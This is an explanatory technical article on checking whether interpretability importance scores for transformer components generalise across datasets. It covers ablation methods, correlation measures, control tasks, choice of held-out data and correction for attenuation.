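# Testing whether an interpretability finding generalises by comparing component importance across datasets

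## What component importance means and what the test asks

Mechanistic interpretability research tries to work out how a trained neural network's internal parts compute its output. A typical finding links a part to a behaviour, for instance one small unit of a language model to the ability to pick the right name to finish a sentence. Researchers usually find such links by removing or altering the part while the network runs on a collection of texts, and measuring how much worse its predictions become. The part's importance score is the average of that change over the texts.

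A component's importance score may differ on other texts. A fairly direct way to check is to recompute the scores on data that played no role in the finding and measure how closely the two sets agree. This comparison is easy to calculate but harder to interpret, because the scores can differ through noise alone, or even when the network does the same job on both datasets.

### The parts of a transformer

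Nearly all of this work concerns transformers, the kind of network behind current language models. A transformer language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and predicts the next token at each position. It first converts each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. In GPT-2 Medium, a small, older model often studied in this literature, the list has 1,024 numbers. Each of the model's 24 layers then adds its output to those numbers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running total the residual stream. At any depth, it is the sum of the embedding and the outputs of all the layers so far, and layers pass information to one another only through it.

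A layer makes two kinds of addition to the residual stream. The first comes from its attention heads, which work in parallel and move information from one position in the text to another. For each position $i$, a head multiplies the residual stream $x_i$ by a matrix to get a value vector, $v_i = W_V x_i$. It then takes a weighted sum of the value vectors at that position and earlier ones, $r_i = \sum_j A_{ij} v_j$, using weights $A_{ij}$ that it computes from the text. A second matrix turns this sum into the head's output, $W_O r_i$. Transformers are often described as joining the heads' results end to end before a final multiplication, but Elhage and colleagues point out that this is equivalent to adding separate outputs. This makes heads convenient to score, because removing one doesn't change the outputs of the others in its layer.

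The second addition comes from the MLP layer (for multilayer perceptron), which works on each position separately:

$$\text{MLP}(x) = W_{\text{proj}}\,\sigma(W_{\text{fc}}\,x + b_{\text{fc}}) + b_{\text{proj}}$$

Here $\sigma$ is a fixed nonlinear function, without which the formula would reduce to a single matrix multiplication plus a constant. The entries of $\sigma(W_{\text{fc}}\,x + b_{\text{fc}})$ are the neurons. Each layer typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has numbers, so GPT-2 Medium has 4,096 per layer.

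After the last layer, a final matrix turns the residual stream into one number per vocabulary entry, called a logit, and a softmax turns the logits into probabilities. The loss at a position is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token, so a lower loss means a better prediction.

A component here is any part of a model that a researcher can score separately. It may be an attention head, a neuron, a whole MLP layer, or a connection between two parts. A connection is one part's output as it is fed into one specific later part. A circuit is a set of components that together account for some behaviour.

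### Scoring a component

Ablation is the most direct way to score a component $c$. Run the model on an input $x$ and note the loss $L(x)$. Run it again with the component's contribution removed and note the new loss, $L_{\setminus c}(x)$. The effect on that one input, and the importance score over a dataset $D$ of $n$ inputs, are

$$s_c(x) = L_{\setminus c}(x) - L(x), \qquad S_c(D) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_c(x_i)$$

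A positive score means the loss rises without the component, so the component was helping. A negative score means the model predicts better without it. For example, *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) mentions several studies that found attention heads that consistently hurt performance on the task being studied.

Removing a component means replacing its activation with something else, and there are several ways to do this. Zero ablation puts in zeros, mean ablation puts in the component's average activation over a dataset, and resample ablation puts in its activation on some other input. Zero is the simplest choice but a somewhat arbitrary one, since it has no special meaning as an activation and may be a value the rest of the network never receives. Mean and resample ablation stay closer to normal operation, but they remove less. As *Transformer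 Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) explains, they delete the information that varies across the dataset and keep whatever is constant. Mean ablation measures the effect of a single average activation, whereas resample ablation, as *The Hydra Effect* (2023) notes, has to average the effects of many replacements.

Mean ablation can therefore make the same head look more important on one dataset than on another, even if the head itself hasn't changed. Suppose a head carries the information that a text is in English. Mean ablation on an all-English dataset leaves that information in place, so the head may look unimportant. On a multilingual dataset, mean ablation removes it, and the head looks important. The result depends on whether the average comes from the discovery dataset or the new one, so a careful study would decide in advance which to use.

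The ablation method affects how components rank, even on the same data. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, scored the heads and MLP layers of GPT-2 Small on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", where the right continuation is "John". Their reference scores came from replacing a component's activations with those from the same sentence with different names. The rank correlation with these scores was 0.825 for mean ablation, 0.828 for resample ablation and 0.590 for zero ablation. A study that scored one dataset with zero ablation and another with mean ablation could find poor agreement solely because the methods differed.

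Activation patching makes the replacement more deliberate. Heimersheim and Nanda's example starts from the question of how a model completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The researcher runs the model on a matching prompt, "The Louvre is in", and saves the activations. The researcher then runs the Colosseum prompt, overwrites one component's activation with the saved one, and looks at how far the output has moved from "Rome" towards "Paris". Since the two prompts differ only in the landmark, components that track grammar or language should show little effect. In symbols, if $Y(x, a)$ is the output measure when the model runs on $x$ with the component's activation set to $a$, the score for a pair of inputs is

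$$s_c(x, x') = Y(x, a_c(x')) - Y(x, a_c(x))$$

and the dataset score is again the mean, this time over pairs. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, define importance in this way. If $Y$ is the loss, a positive score still marks a helpful component. If $Y$ is the gap between the logits of the right and wrong answers, as in many papers, a helpful component gets a negative score, and a reader comparing two papers has to check which convention each one uses.

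A component's measured importance also depends on the direction of patching. Suppose either of two heads is enough to produce the right answer. Corrupting one of them in a clean run changes nothing, because the other still produces the answer, so neither head appears important. Both appear important when patching goes the other way, because restoring either one in a corrupted run recovers the right answer.

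Both methods need a separate run of the model for each component, which can mean billions of runs. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion neuron activations for a single 1,024-token prompt in Chinchilla 70B, a large language model. Gradient methods such as attribution patching instead estimate the effects of all components from one backward pass. They multiply the gradient of the output measure with respect to each component's activation by the change that the patch would make to that activation. This is a linear extrapolation, and Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, show that strong curvature in the later layers can give the estimated effect the wrong size or even the wrong sign.

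### Signed averages and averages of absolute values

Papers differ in what they do with the signs when they average, and for a comparison across datasets the difference is large. Take two invented heads and four inputs from each dataset:

| Head and dataset | Effect on each input | Signed average | Average of absolute values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head P, dataset A | +0.4, +0.3, +0.2, −0.1 | +0.20 | 0.25 |
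| Head P, dataset B | −0.4, −0.3, −0.2, +0.1 | −0.20 | 0.25 |
| Head Q, dataset A | +0.5, −0.5, +0.5, −0.5 | 0 | 0.50 |

Head P helps on dataset A and does equal harm on dataset B. The signed average shows this reversal, but the average of absolute values is 0.25 on both datasets, which would count as perfect agreement. Head Q has a large effect on every input, but its positive and negative effects cancel, so a researcher who looked only at the signed average would conclude that it does nothing.

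The signed average measures whether a component helps or hurts on balance on a given dataset, while the average of absolute values measures how much the output depends on the component in either direction. Only the signed average can reveal a sign flip. Taking the absolute value after averaging would also hide the flip, giving head P 0.20 on both datasets.

Kramár and colleagues use both orders of operation. They define a component's contribution as the absolute value of its average effect, then put the absolute value inside the average when they estimate it, because effects of opposite sign often cancel across a dataset and an important component could slip through. Their measure of the problem is a cancellation ratio,

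$$1 - \frac{\left|\sum_i s_c(x_i)\right|}{\sum_i \left|s_c(x_i)\right|}$$

which is 0 when all effects point the same way and 1 when they cancel completely. Head P has a ratio of 0.2 on either dataset and head Q a ratio of 1.

Absolute scores are common in published work. *Importance Scoring of Transformer Attention Heads in Learning Tabular Data* (2026) uses them to stop opposite signs from cancelling. *Reallocating Attention Across Layers to Reduce Multimodal Hallucination* (2025) uses an absolute score for its importance maps and a signed score to separate supportive heads from potentially harmful ones. Its signed score has the opposite sign to an ablation score because it measures how the loss changes when a head is amplified. A researcher who saves the signed effect on every input can compute signed or absolute averages later. Absolute averages alone can still be correlated across datasets,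 but a high correlation would be compatible with every component having reversed its role.

### An average belongs to a component and a dataset together

The score $S_c(D)$ depends on the dataset $D$ as well as the component $c$. Suppose a head lowers the loss by 0.6 on questions and raises it by 0.2 on statements. If a fraction $p$ of the inputs are questions and the rest are statements, the head's score is $0.6p - 0.2(1-p) = 0.8p - 0.2$. The score is +0.20 when half the inputs are questions and −0.12 when one in ten are. Both scores are correct, and the head affects each type of input the same way in both datasets, but it is helpful overall only in the first.

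Méloux and colleagues make much the same point in statistical terms. They treat a component's importance as a random quantity that varies with the sampled inputs and the replacement activations. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, use causal inference to argue that an ablation or a patch supports a claim about the average change in some output measure over a set of prompts. If changing certain activations makes a model refuse harmful requests in the prompts a researcher tried, the intervention works under those conditions, but this doesn't establish whether it would work against a new kind of jailbreak, a prompt written to get round the refusals. A claim about the component that doesn't specify a dataset may well be true, but it needs more evidence than the measurement provides.

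Averaging scores over a dataset can also hide that the model is doing different things on different examples. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, object that averaging treats every example as an instance of the same computation. They tried it on a dataset where that was false, because half the prompts were additions and half asked which object was in which box. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the circuit they found on the mixture recovered 0.92 of the full model's performance on addition and 0.70 on boxes. The circuit they found on addition alone scored −0.17 on boxes, worse than having no circuit at all, so the mixture's scores could wrongly suggest that one mechanism serves both tasks.

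A component's importance score also depends on the rest of the network. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, note that if two heads do the same job, removing either one has little effect but removing both has a large one. Scoring components one at a time therefore understates the importance of both heads. Testing on a second dataset does not fix this, because the scores can agree perfectly across the two datasets and still be too low on each.

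The scored items need not be components. Sometimes the claim is that a layer handles certain words in a fixed way, and then the natural thing to score is the token type, a vocabulary entry such as "since", as opposed to a token occurrence, one appearance of "since" in a text. The researcher holds the layer fixed, measures the effect of altering it at every position, and averages over the occurrences of each type:

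$$S_w(D) = \frac{1}{n_w}\sum_{i\,:\,\text{token}_i = w} s(i)$$

where $n_w$ is the number of times that $w$ occurs in $D$ and $s(i)$ is the change in loss at position $i$. Balogh (2026), in *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted*, scored words in this way to see which of them need an MLP layer's nonlinearity. The same caution applies, perhaps with more force, because a word never occurs without a context and a dataset supplies only some of the contexts it could have.

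### The logic and order of the test

It helps to split a measured score into three parts:

$$S_c(D) = f_c + g_c(D) + e_c(D)$$

The first part, $f_c$, is the same for an item in every dataset. The second, $g_c(D)$, depends on the kinds of text in $D$, and the third is sampling error from using finitely many inputs. The fixed-property hypothesis holds that differences between items' scores come mostly from $f_c$. It predicts that items with high scores on one dataset will have high scores on another, with the same sign. The rival hypothesis holds that the differences come mostly from $g_c(D)$. The pattern would then be real but specific to the discovery dataset, just as a neuron can seem to represent one theme in one corpus and a different theme in the next. This hypothesis predicts little agreement between datasets with different kinds of text.

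Sampling error lowers agreement under either hypothesis, so a low correlation is hard to interpret without knowing how large that error was. If the second dataset closely resembles the first, $g_c$ will be similar in both, and the scores will agree even if they don't reflect a fixed property of the component.

The test compares component importance across datasets within a single model. Whether a finding carries over to another model, or to a second training run of the same design, is a separate question. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) addresses it. A head whose scores agree on every dataset may still have no counterpart in another model.

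In order, the test goes like this:

1. Score every item on the discovery dataset, keeping the signs and the effect on each input.
2. Select the items that the finding is about, usually those above some threshold, and write the threshold down.
3. Score the items again on held-out data, with the same model, ablation method and output measure. The first scores cannot stand in for this, however high they were, because a threshold favours items that sampling error pushed upwards. It is worth using one held-out dataset from the same domain and one from another, since a pattern that survives only within the domain may be a property of the domain.
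4. Correlate the two sets of scores across items.
5. Count the items whose sign has flipped, and the selected items that no longer pass the threshold.
6. Compare both results with what noise allows. Effects vary from input to input, so even a perfectly fixed property would give a correlation below 1, and some flips among items with scores near zero.
7. Test transfer: take the components found on one dataset and check whether they do the same work on the other.

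The last step takes the most work, but it is useful even after a clear result from the correlation, because disagreement about which parts matter does not settle whether the computation differs. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, had five models copy sequences of common or rare tokens and found a different-looking circuit for each frequency range. Each circuit worked about as well on the other ranges' inputs as on its own. Rai and colleagues ran a similar exchange between variants of the same task, such as sentences with two names and sentences with three, but both circuits worked on the other variant in only 43 of 136 pairs.

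## Correlating importance scores across datasets

Each component $c$ has an importance score $x_c = S_c(A)$ on the discovery dataset $A$ and a score $y_c = S_c(B)$ on a held-out dataset $B$. Researchers usually summarise these pairs with a Pearson correlation, a Spearman correlation or the overlap between the highest-scoring components. These summaries can disagree badly on the same data, so it matters which one a paper reports.

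### Pearson, Spearman and Jaccard

The Pearson correlation measures how closely the pairs follow a straight line. With $\bar{x}$ and $\bar{y}$ for the mean scores on the two datasets,

$$r = \frac{\sum_c (x_c - \bar{x})(y_c - \bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum_c (x_c - \bar{x})^2 \, \sum_c (y_c - \bar{y})^2}}$$

The Pearson correlation is 1 when the pairs of scores lie on a rising line, −1 when they lie on a falling one, and near 0 when they have no linear relation. A component far from the average on both datasets adds a large product to the numerator, so one or two extreme components can largely determine the result.

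The Spearman correlation replaces each score with its rank and applies the Pearson formula to the ranks. This stops a component with an extreme score from dominating the result, but it discards the sizes of the gaps between scores. The order of fifty heads with almost no effect then counts as much as the order of fifty heads that matter, even though the order of the weak heads may be pure noise.

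The Jaccard index looks only at the top of each list. Take the $k$ highest-scoring components on each dataset, call the two sets $T_A$ and $T_B$, and divide the number of components in both sets by the number in either:

$$J = \frac{|T_A \cap T_B|}{|T_A \cup T_B|}$$

It ignores the order within the top sets and everything below the cutoff. Here is how the measures treat eight invented heads:

| Head | Score on A | Score on B | Rank on A | Rank on B |
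|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.10 | −0.02 | 3 | 8 |
| 4 | 0.08 | 0.01 | 4 | 7 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 5 | 6 |
| 6 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 6 | 5 |
| 7 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 7 | 4 |
| 8 | −0.02 | 0.10 | 8 | 3 |

The Pearson correlation is 0.97, the Spearman correlation is 0.17, and the Jaccard index of the top three heads is 0.5. The Pearson correlation is high only because of head 1, and it falls to −0.30 across the other seven heads. The Spearman correlation is low because heads 3 to 8 rank in exactly the reverse order on the two datasets. The Jaccard index depends on the cutoff, and is 1 for the top two heads and 0.33 for the top four.

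The results on dataset B support the original finding if it was that head 1 matters most. If the finding was that heads 1 to 4 perform a task together, half of it fails on dataset B, and the Pearson correlation hides this.

None of the three measures changes when the same amount is added to or subtracted from every score on a dataset. Subtracting 1 from every score on B would make all eight heads harmful there but leave all three results the same. Sign flips therefore need to be counted separately.

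Overlap should also be compared with the level expected by chance. Two random sets of $k$ components out of $N$ share $k^2/N$ components on average, so overlap can be high by chance when $k$ is a large fraction of $N$. Many papers report the shared fraction of the top set, $o$, instead of the Jaccard index. For sets of equal size, $J = o/(2-o)$, so a 50% overlap corresponds to a Jaccard index of 0.33.

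### An early test on translation and BERT

Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019) ran an early version of this test in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?* To find out how many attention heads a trained transformer needs, they removed heads one at a time by zero ablation. They used two models, an English-to-French translation model and BERT, an early language model that reads a whole text at once. They had trained BERT further to judge whether one sentence follows from another.

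The translation model's encoder, the part that reads the English sentence, has 96 self-attention heads, and only 8 of them changed translation quality significantly when removed. For 4 of those 8, removal improved the translations. Removing an encoder head never lowered the model's score on BLEU, a standard measure of translation quality, by more than 0.53 points from its starting value of 36.05.

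Michel and colleagues then checked whether these results held beyond their original test sets. They repeated the ablations on an out-of-domain test set for each model and found correlations above 0.5 between a head's effect on one set and its effect on the other. They also found that the heads with the largest effects in one domain tended to have the largest effects in the other, and concluded that the most important heads are "universally" important.

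That conclusion is plausible for the few heads with large effects, but the correlation is weak evidence about the rest. If 88 of 96 encoder heads have no detectable effect, their measured scores are mostly noise, and the extreme heads probably account for most of the correlation, as head 1 does in the table. Noise also lowers the coefficient, so the true scores could agree almost perfectly even if the measured correlation is just above 0.5. Checking whether they do requires an estimate of the scores' reliability.

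### Recent measurements

Scoring attention heads one at a time works poorly when many heads each contribute a little. In *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision–Language Models*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025) found that in 80% of cases, no single head of LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that answers questions about images, accounted for more than 5% of the change in the answer's logit. They instead cut off a random 75% of heads from the image, repeated this 10,000 times for each input, and fitted a linear regression to predict the logit from which heads were left intact. Each head's score is its regression coefficient.

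They then checked whether the scores depended on the wording of the question. They scored the heads again with nine rewordings of "What is the main object in the image?", and the new scores had cosine similarities of 0.91 to 0.97 with the originals. They also tried 300 images in three styles: photographs, sketches and clip art. The same heads seemed to matter for the same kinds of object in all three styles, but the evidence is only plots and clusters, with no coefficient for the agreement between styles.

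Cosine similarity tends to be higher than Pearson correlation because it doesn't subtract the means. For heads 2 to 8 in the table, the cosine similarity is 0.43, while the Pearson correlation is −0.30. If most heads have small positive scores on both datasets, the cosine similarity will be fairly high even if the scores are otherwise unrelated. The cosine similarities of 0.91 to 0.97 are good evidence that rewording a question makes little difference, but they can't be compared directly with a Pearson correlation from another paper.

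Agreement is weaker when the task changes. Yang, Liu and Nie (2026), in *Beyond Head Importance*, studied four video models with 384 heads each. They ablated a random quarter of the heads 3,000 times and scored each head by the average loss of accuracy in the trials that included it. They did this for recognising actions and again for recognising objects or scenes:

| Model | Spearman correlation | Top 96 heads in common (24 by chance) | Jaccard index |
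|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 0.61 | 57 | 0.42 |
| V-JEPA 2 | 0.43 | 51 | 0.36 |
| VideoMAE | 0.43 | 46 | 0.32 |
| VideoMAE V2 | 0.17 | 34 | 0.22 |

All four models have a Jaccard index above the 0.14 or so expected by chance. But VideoMAE V2's Spearman correlation of 0.17 is weak evidence that it relies on the same heads for both tasks. It is hard to tell how much of the mismatch between tasks is noise, because each trial removes 96 heads at once and a single head contributes little to the drop in performance.

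Search models show a similar spread. In *How BERT-based Cross-Encoders Model Relevance in Information Retrieval?*, Vast, Van Cooten and colleagues (2026) studied three BERT-type models that judge how relevant a document is to a query. They scored neurons and attention heads on four datasets from the models' training domain and six from outside it. They used integrated gradients, which adds up a component's influence as the input changes gradually from a neutral baseline to the real text, and kept the top 1% of components for each dataset.

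In the smallest model, MiniLM, much the same components ranked in the top 1% on all six outside datasets, while almost none did in the two larger MonoBERT models. Vast and colleagues conclude that MiniLM has learned a more consistent mechanism. That may be right, though requiring a component to rank in the top 1% on all six datasets is a strict test. If a component that belongs in the top 1% has an independent 80% chance of ranking there on each dataset, it will do so on all six only 26% of the time.

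They also report that the components important on all ten datasets are a subset of those important on all six outside datasets, and take this as a sign that the models use extra components out of domain. But any component important on all ten datasets is necessarily important on those six. An informative test would compare how much the set shrinks when the other four datasets are added with how much it shrinks when four more outside datasets are added instead. Their analysis includes neither this test nor a plain correlation between datasets.

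Model size may also matter. *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels* (2026) used ablation to find the heads that language models rely on when they reproduce memorised text. The top 20% of heads overlapped strongly between examples from the same domain and less between examples from different domains, and the overlap between domains was smaller in larger models. In the 32-billion-parameter OLMo3 models, about 1.4% of heads were important in every domain.

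The highest correlations come from studies that score heads by attention instead of ablation. *Mechanistic Insights into Functional Sparsity in Multimodal LLMs via CoRe Heads* (Sun, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much attention each head of Qwen3-VL-4B directs from the question to the relevant part of an image, video or document. Spearman correlations between four datasets ranged from 0.79 to 0.92, and about 30 heads scored highly on all four.

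Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Broader Look into MLLM's Retrieval Heads*, hid a six-digit number in a video, either as speech or as a one-second banner, and kept everything else the same. In eight models, the Spearman correlation between heads' importance scores in the two conditions was 0.88 to 0.92, and 69% to 83% of the top 5% of heads were the same. The correlations fell when the target was a natural image instead of a number, so the type of target seemed to matter more than whether it was presented as sound or visually.

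However, a head's attention does not measure its importance. Kim and colleagues found no significant correlation between the attention a head pays to an image and its contribution to the answer. A head can attend to the same thing on every dataset and contribute nothing on any. Wang and colleagues deal with this by ablating the heads they found. In Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, this reduced accuracy on the spoken numbers from 98.3% to 0%, while ablating as many random heads from the same layers left it at 96.9%. This confirms that the top heads matter as a group, but it does not show that the ranking of the other 95% reflects importance.

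The cutoff can also change the measured overlap in real data, as it does in the invented table. In *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?* (2026), comics and ordinary photographs had 85 of their top 100 heads in common, a Jaccard index of 0.74. The top head was also the same, but at cutoffs from about three to eight heads, only a third matched. A paper that reported just one cutoff could therefore make the overlap look high or low.

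### Components that matter for every input

A high correlation can also be real without being evidence about the finding. Nearly every input depends on some components, so removing them hurts performance on almost any dataset. Suppose dataset A in the invented table contains sentences about who gave what to whom, and the finding is that heads 3 and 4 keep track of the names, while head 1 does something that any text needs. Dataset B could be recipes with no names in them, and the Pearson correlation would still be 0.97.

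The correlation reflects the fixed part $f_c$ of the three-part score from the previous section, but it doesn't distinguish a component's general usefulness from the particular function a researcher has in mind. It can support the claim that a head matters on both datasets without adding evidence that the head tracks names.

Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, show how large the problem can be. They found circuits in five language models for six tasks, including addition, true-or-false logic and school science questions. For each example, they took the 10% of heads and MLP layers with the highest scores, then kept the components that recurred in at least half of a task's examples. These circuits looked very stable, covering a median of 88.6% of the components selected for a single example.

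But circuits for different tasks were nearly as similar, with an average Jaccard index of 0.56. Removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit. With a different scoring method, the gap was 5.4 points, still small. In Llama-3.2-3B, all six circuits shared 17 components: 14 MLP layers and three attention heads. One of the heads was an attention sink, which sends most of its attention to the start of the text regardless of content.

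Earlier researchers found that two tasks in GPT-2 Medium share 78% of their attention heads, and took this as a sign of a common algorithm. Li and Subramani object that every task may need those heads. Their objection doesn't show that the earlier interpretation was wrong, but it does mean that the evidence should have included the overlap with an unrelated task.

### Correcting for general importance

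The simplest correction is to correlate ranks instead of raw scores. This stops one or two very important components from determining the result, as the drop from 0.97 to 0.17 in the table shows. It helps much less when general importance varies smoothly across hundreds of components, because general importance then determines most of the ranking too.

Another correction is to subtract each layer's mean score on each dataset before correlating, because differences in importance between whole layers can produce a correlation on their own. Suppose two layers have three heads each. In one layer the scores are 0.50, 0.55 and 0.60 on dataset A and 0.60, 0.55 and 0.50 on dataset B. In the other they are 0.05, 0.10 and 0.15 on A and 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05 on B. The correlation within each layer is −1, but across all six heads it is 0.94.

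A correlation computed over attention heads and MLP layers together may show little more than that MLP layers matter on both datasets. MLP layers make up only about 4% of the components in Llama-3.2-3B but up to 41% of the circuits that Li and Subramani found in that model. It is safer to compute the correlation over heads alone.

A control task tests for the confound by scoring the same components on a third dataset $C$, which requires ordinary reading and text prediction but doesn't involve the behaviour in the finding. If scores on two sets of name sentences correlate at 0.8, and scores on name sentences and arithmetic also correlate at 0.8, the first correlation is no evidence of anything specific to names. Wang and colleagues build a control into each score by asking an uninformative question about the same video and subtracting the attention it produces.

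Researchers can also exclude the generally important components and examine the rest. *Neuron Level Analysis of Large Language Model in Legal Domain Reasoning* (2026) took the top 0.5% of neurons for each of seven tasks and dropped those that appeared in all seven lists. In several models, disabling the remaining neurons from one task's list hurt performance only on that task.

Removing the common part doesn't always work so well. When Li and Subramani ablated the components that only one of two tasks used, the damage to other tasks was usually about as large as the damage to that task. Addition was the exception, losing 95% of its accuracy while the others lost 25%. *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?* reports that the 15 heads unique to comics and the 15 unique to photographs had no more effect than random heads from the same layers. What remains after the removal may just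 be noise, so it needs an ablation test. Checking that it overlaps less between tasks is not enough, because deleting the common part guarantees that.

Partial correlation uses the control scores without deleting anything. Write $r_{AB}$ for the correlation between datasets $A$ and $B$, and $r_{AC}$ and $r_{BC}$ for their correlations with the control. Then

$$r_{AB \cdot C} = \frac{r_{AB} - r_{AC}\, r_{BC}}{\sqrt{(1 - r_{AC}^2)(1 - r_{BC}^2)}}$$

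Computing the partial correlation is the same as predicting the scores on $A$ from those on the control $C$ with a straight line, doing the same for $B$, and correlating the two sets of prediction errors. Suppose $r_{AB}$ is 0.80. If $A$ and $B$ each correlate with the control at 0.85, the partial correlation is $(0.80 - 0.7225)/(1 - 0.7225) = 0.28$, so the control accounts for most of the agreement between them. If they each correlate with it at only 0.30, the partial correlation is 0.78, and the control accounts for almost none of the agreement.

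If the control task also uses the mechanism in question, the formula subtracts the effect the researcher hoped to find. When the control scores are noisy, it subtracts too little and some general importance remains. If a straight line fits badly, the researcher can fit a curve instead and correlate the errors from that.

### Choosing the held-out data

"Held-out" can mean anything from fifty more sentences out of the same file to text in another language. It helps to think of the options as a ladder, where each rung changes something more than the one below:

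| Rung | What changes | What failure suggests |
|---|---|---|
| New sample | Only which examples the researcher happened to draw | The scores are too noisy to compare |
| New documents | The particular texts, but not their kind | A few documents, with their topics and stock phrases, drove the scores |
| New template | The wording or layout, but not the task | The finding depends on a position, a word or a sentence pattern |
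| New domain | The kind of text, and often much else | The finding is specific to a domain, or something else changed along with it |

A low correlation between datasets is hard to interpret without first knowing how well scores correlate between samples of the same dataset. Suppose scores from news articles and computer code correlate at 0.3. If scores from two samples of news also correlate at 0.3, the researcher can't tell whether code is different and needs more data. If they correlate at 0.95, the drop to 0.3 reflects a real difference between news and code.

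Researchers who work with running text can easily overlook that a new sample of sentences may not come from new documents. If they shuffle all the sentences in a corpus and split them in half, both halves will contain sentences from the same articles. A name or phrase that one article repeats forty times will then raise the same scores in each half. Splitting by document avoids this by keeping all of an article's sentences in the same half.

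When only the template changes, the finding by Kim and colleagues held under the rewordings they tried, at least for simple questions in one model. Most of the circuit exchanges by Rai and colleagues failed in at least one direction, so a small change in sentence form can be enough to break a finding.

The comparison with a new domain is the hardest to interpret. Going from news to code changes the vocabulary, the sentence length, how predictable the next token is and, with mean ablation, perhaps the replacement value. One way to avoid this problem is to change one thing and hold the rest fixed, as Wang and colleagues do with spoken and displayed numbers.

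Work on shrinking models gives a reason to expect that importance scores will sometimes differ across datasets. Mixture-of-experts models contain many MLP blocks, called experts, and use a few of them for each token. To shrink such a model, engineers can score the experts on a sample of text and delete the least useful. In *Towards Robust Calibration Dataset for Domain-General Mixture of Experts Pruning* (2026), scoring on mathematics gave the best pruned model for a mathematics test, while scoring on general web text gave the best one for a test of general knowledge. We would expect this if the importance of experts depends on the domain, but the tests measured the pruned models' performance, not the agreement between scores.

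Testing on one new domain is not enough, either. In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2026) tested whether success on one out-of-distribution test set, meaning one unlike the training data, predicts success on another. They studied whole models, but the same reasoning applies to components. They trained models further on one dataset of sentence pairs, saved versions along the way, and tested each version on seven other datasets. Versions that do well on one dataset tend to do well on all of them, which is the same confound as general importance, so they used a partial correlation to control for performance on the original dataset.

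No consistent pattern remained. The partial correlation between two of the test sets, SNLI and PAWS, was 0.78 in SmolLM 3B and −0.88 in OLMo2 32B, although both models had trained on the same data. A version of OPT 30B had an accuracy of 86.0% on one outside dataset and 49.7% on another, where guessing would give 50%. Testing it on either dataset alone would have given the wrong idea of how well it generalises.

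For importance scores, this suggests using several datasets on the top rung and reporting every correlation, since an average can hide one domain where the finding fails completely. Three or four domains that differ in known ways are probably more useful than one very large dataset, because more data from a single domain reduces noise but doesn't show whether the finding holds in other domains.

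## How high a correlation to expect

Noise alone can produce a low correlation between datasets, even if each component's true importance is the same in all of them. A researcher who knows how noisy the scores are can calculate beforehand what correlation to expect in that case. The method comes from psychology, where researchers have used short, noisy tests for more than a century.

### Reliability and attenuation

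The three-part formula from earlier separates the sampling error $e_c(D)$ from everything else in a score. Here it is enough to add the other parts together and call the sum the item's true score on that dataset:

$$S_c(D) = T_c(D) + e_c(D), \qquad T_c(D) = f_c + g_c(D)$$

The true score is what a researcher would get from an unlimited supply of the same kind of text. "True" only means free of sampling error, so a head can have one true score on news and another on code. The reliability of a set of scores is the share of their variance, across items, that comes from the true scores:

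$$\rho = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(T)}{\mathrm{Var}(T) + \mathrm{Var}(e)}$$

With a reliability of 1, every difference between items is real. With a reliability of 0, the ranking of the items is pure chance.

Now take scores $x$ on dataset $A$ and $y$ on dataset $B$. If the sampling errors are unrelated to each other and to the true scores, they add nothing to the covariance, so $\mathrm{Cov}(x, y) = \mathrm{Cov}(T_A, T_B)$. They do widen the spread of the measured scores. Since $\rho_A = \mathrm{Var}(T_A)/\mathrm{Var}(x)$, the standard deviation of $x$ is $\mathrm{SD}(T_A)/\sqrt{\rho_A}$, and likewise for $y$. A correlation is the covariance divided by both standard deviations, which gives

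$$r_{xy} = r_{T_A T_B}\,\sqrt{\rho_A\,\rho_B}$$

The correlation ceiling is the value of this formula when the true scores agree perfectly, $\sqrt{\rho_A \rho_B}$.

The psychologist Charles Spearman described the effect in a 1904 paper and called the weakened correlation "attenuated". *Classical Test Theory and the Measurement of Reliability* includes the passage. Revelle (2014), in *Charles Spearman*, credits the same paper with splitting an observed score into a true score and an error. In another paper that year, Spearman reviewed studies that had found no link between simple mental tests and ratings of intelligence, and attributed much of this failure to poor measurement. A low correlation between datasets could easily be misread in the same way, as evidence that a finding doesn't generalise when the cause is poor measurement of component importance.

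Scoring more components does not close the gap between the observed correlation and the true one. A derivation in *An Introduction to the theory of statistics* includes this warning about extra observations, each of which is a pair of scores and so corresponds here to one component. Scoring ten times as many neurons gives a more precise estimate of the attenuated correlation, but only more text per neuron brings that correlation closer to the true one.

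A researcher can also estimate the true correlation by dividing the measured correlation by the ceiling. If the measured value is 0.30 and the reliabilities are 0.6 and 0.7, the estimate is $0.30/\sqrt{0.42} = 0.46$. Schumacker, in *Disattenuating Correlation Coefficients*, passes on the cautions that this corrected value is unsuitable for significance tests and is no substitute for precise measurement. It can also exceed 1, in which case the advice is to report 1. But it helps to show whether a correlation is low because of measurement error or because the two sets of scores are really unrelated.

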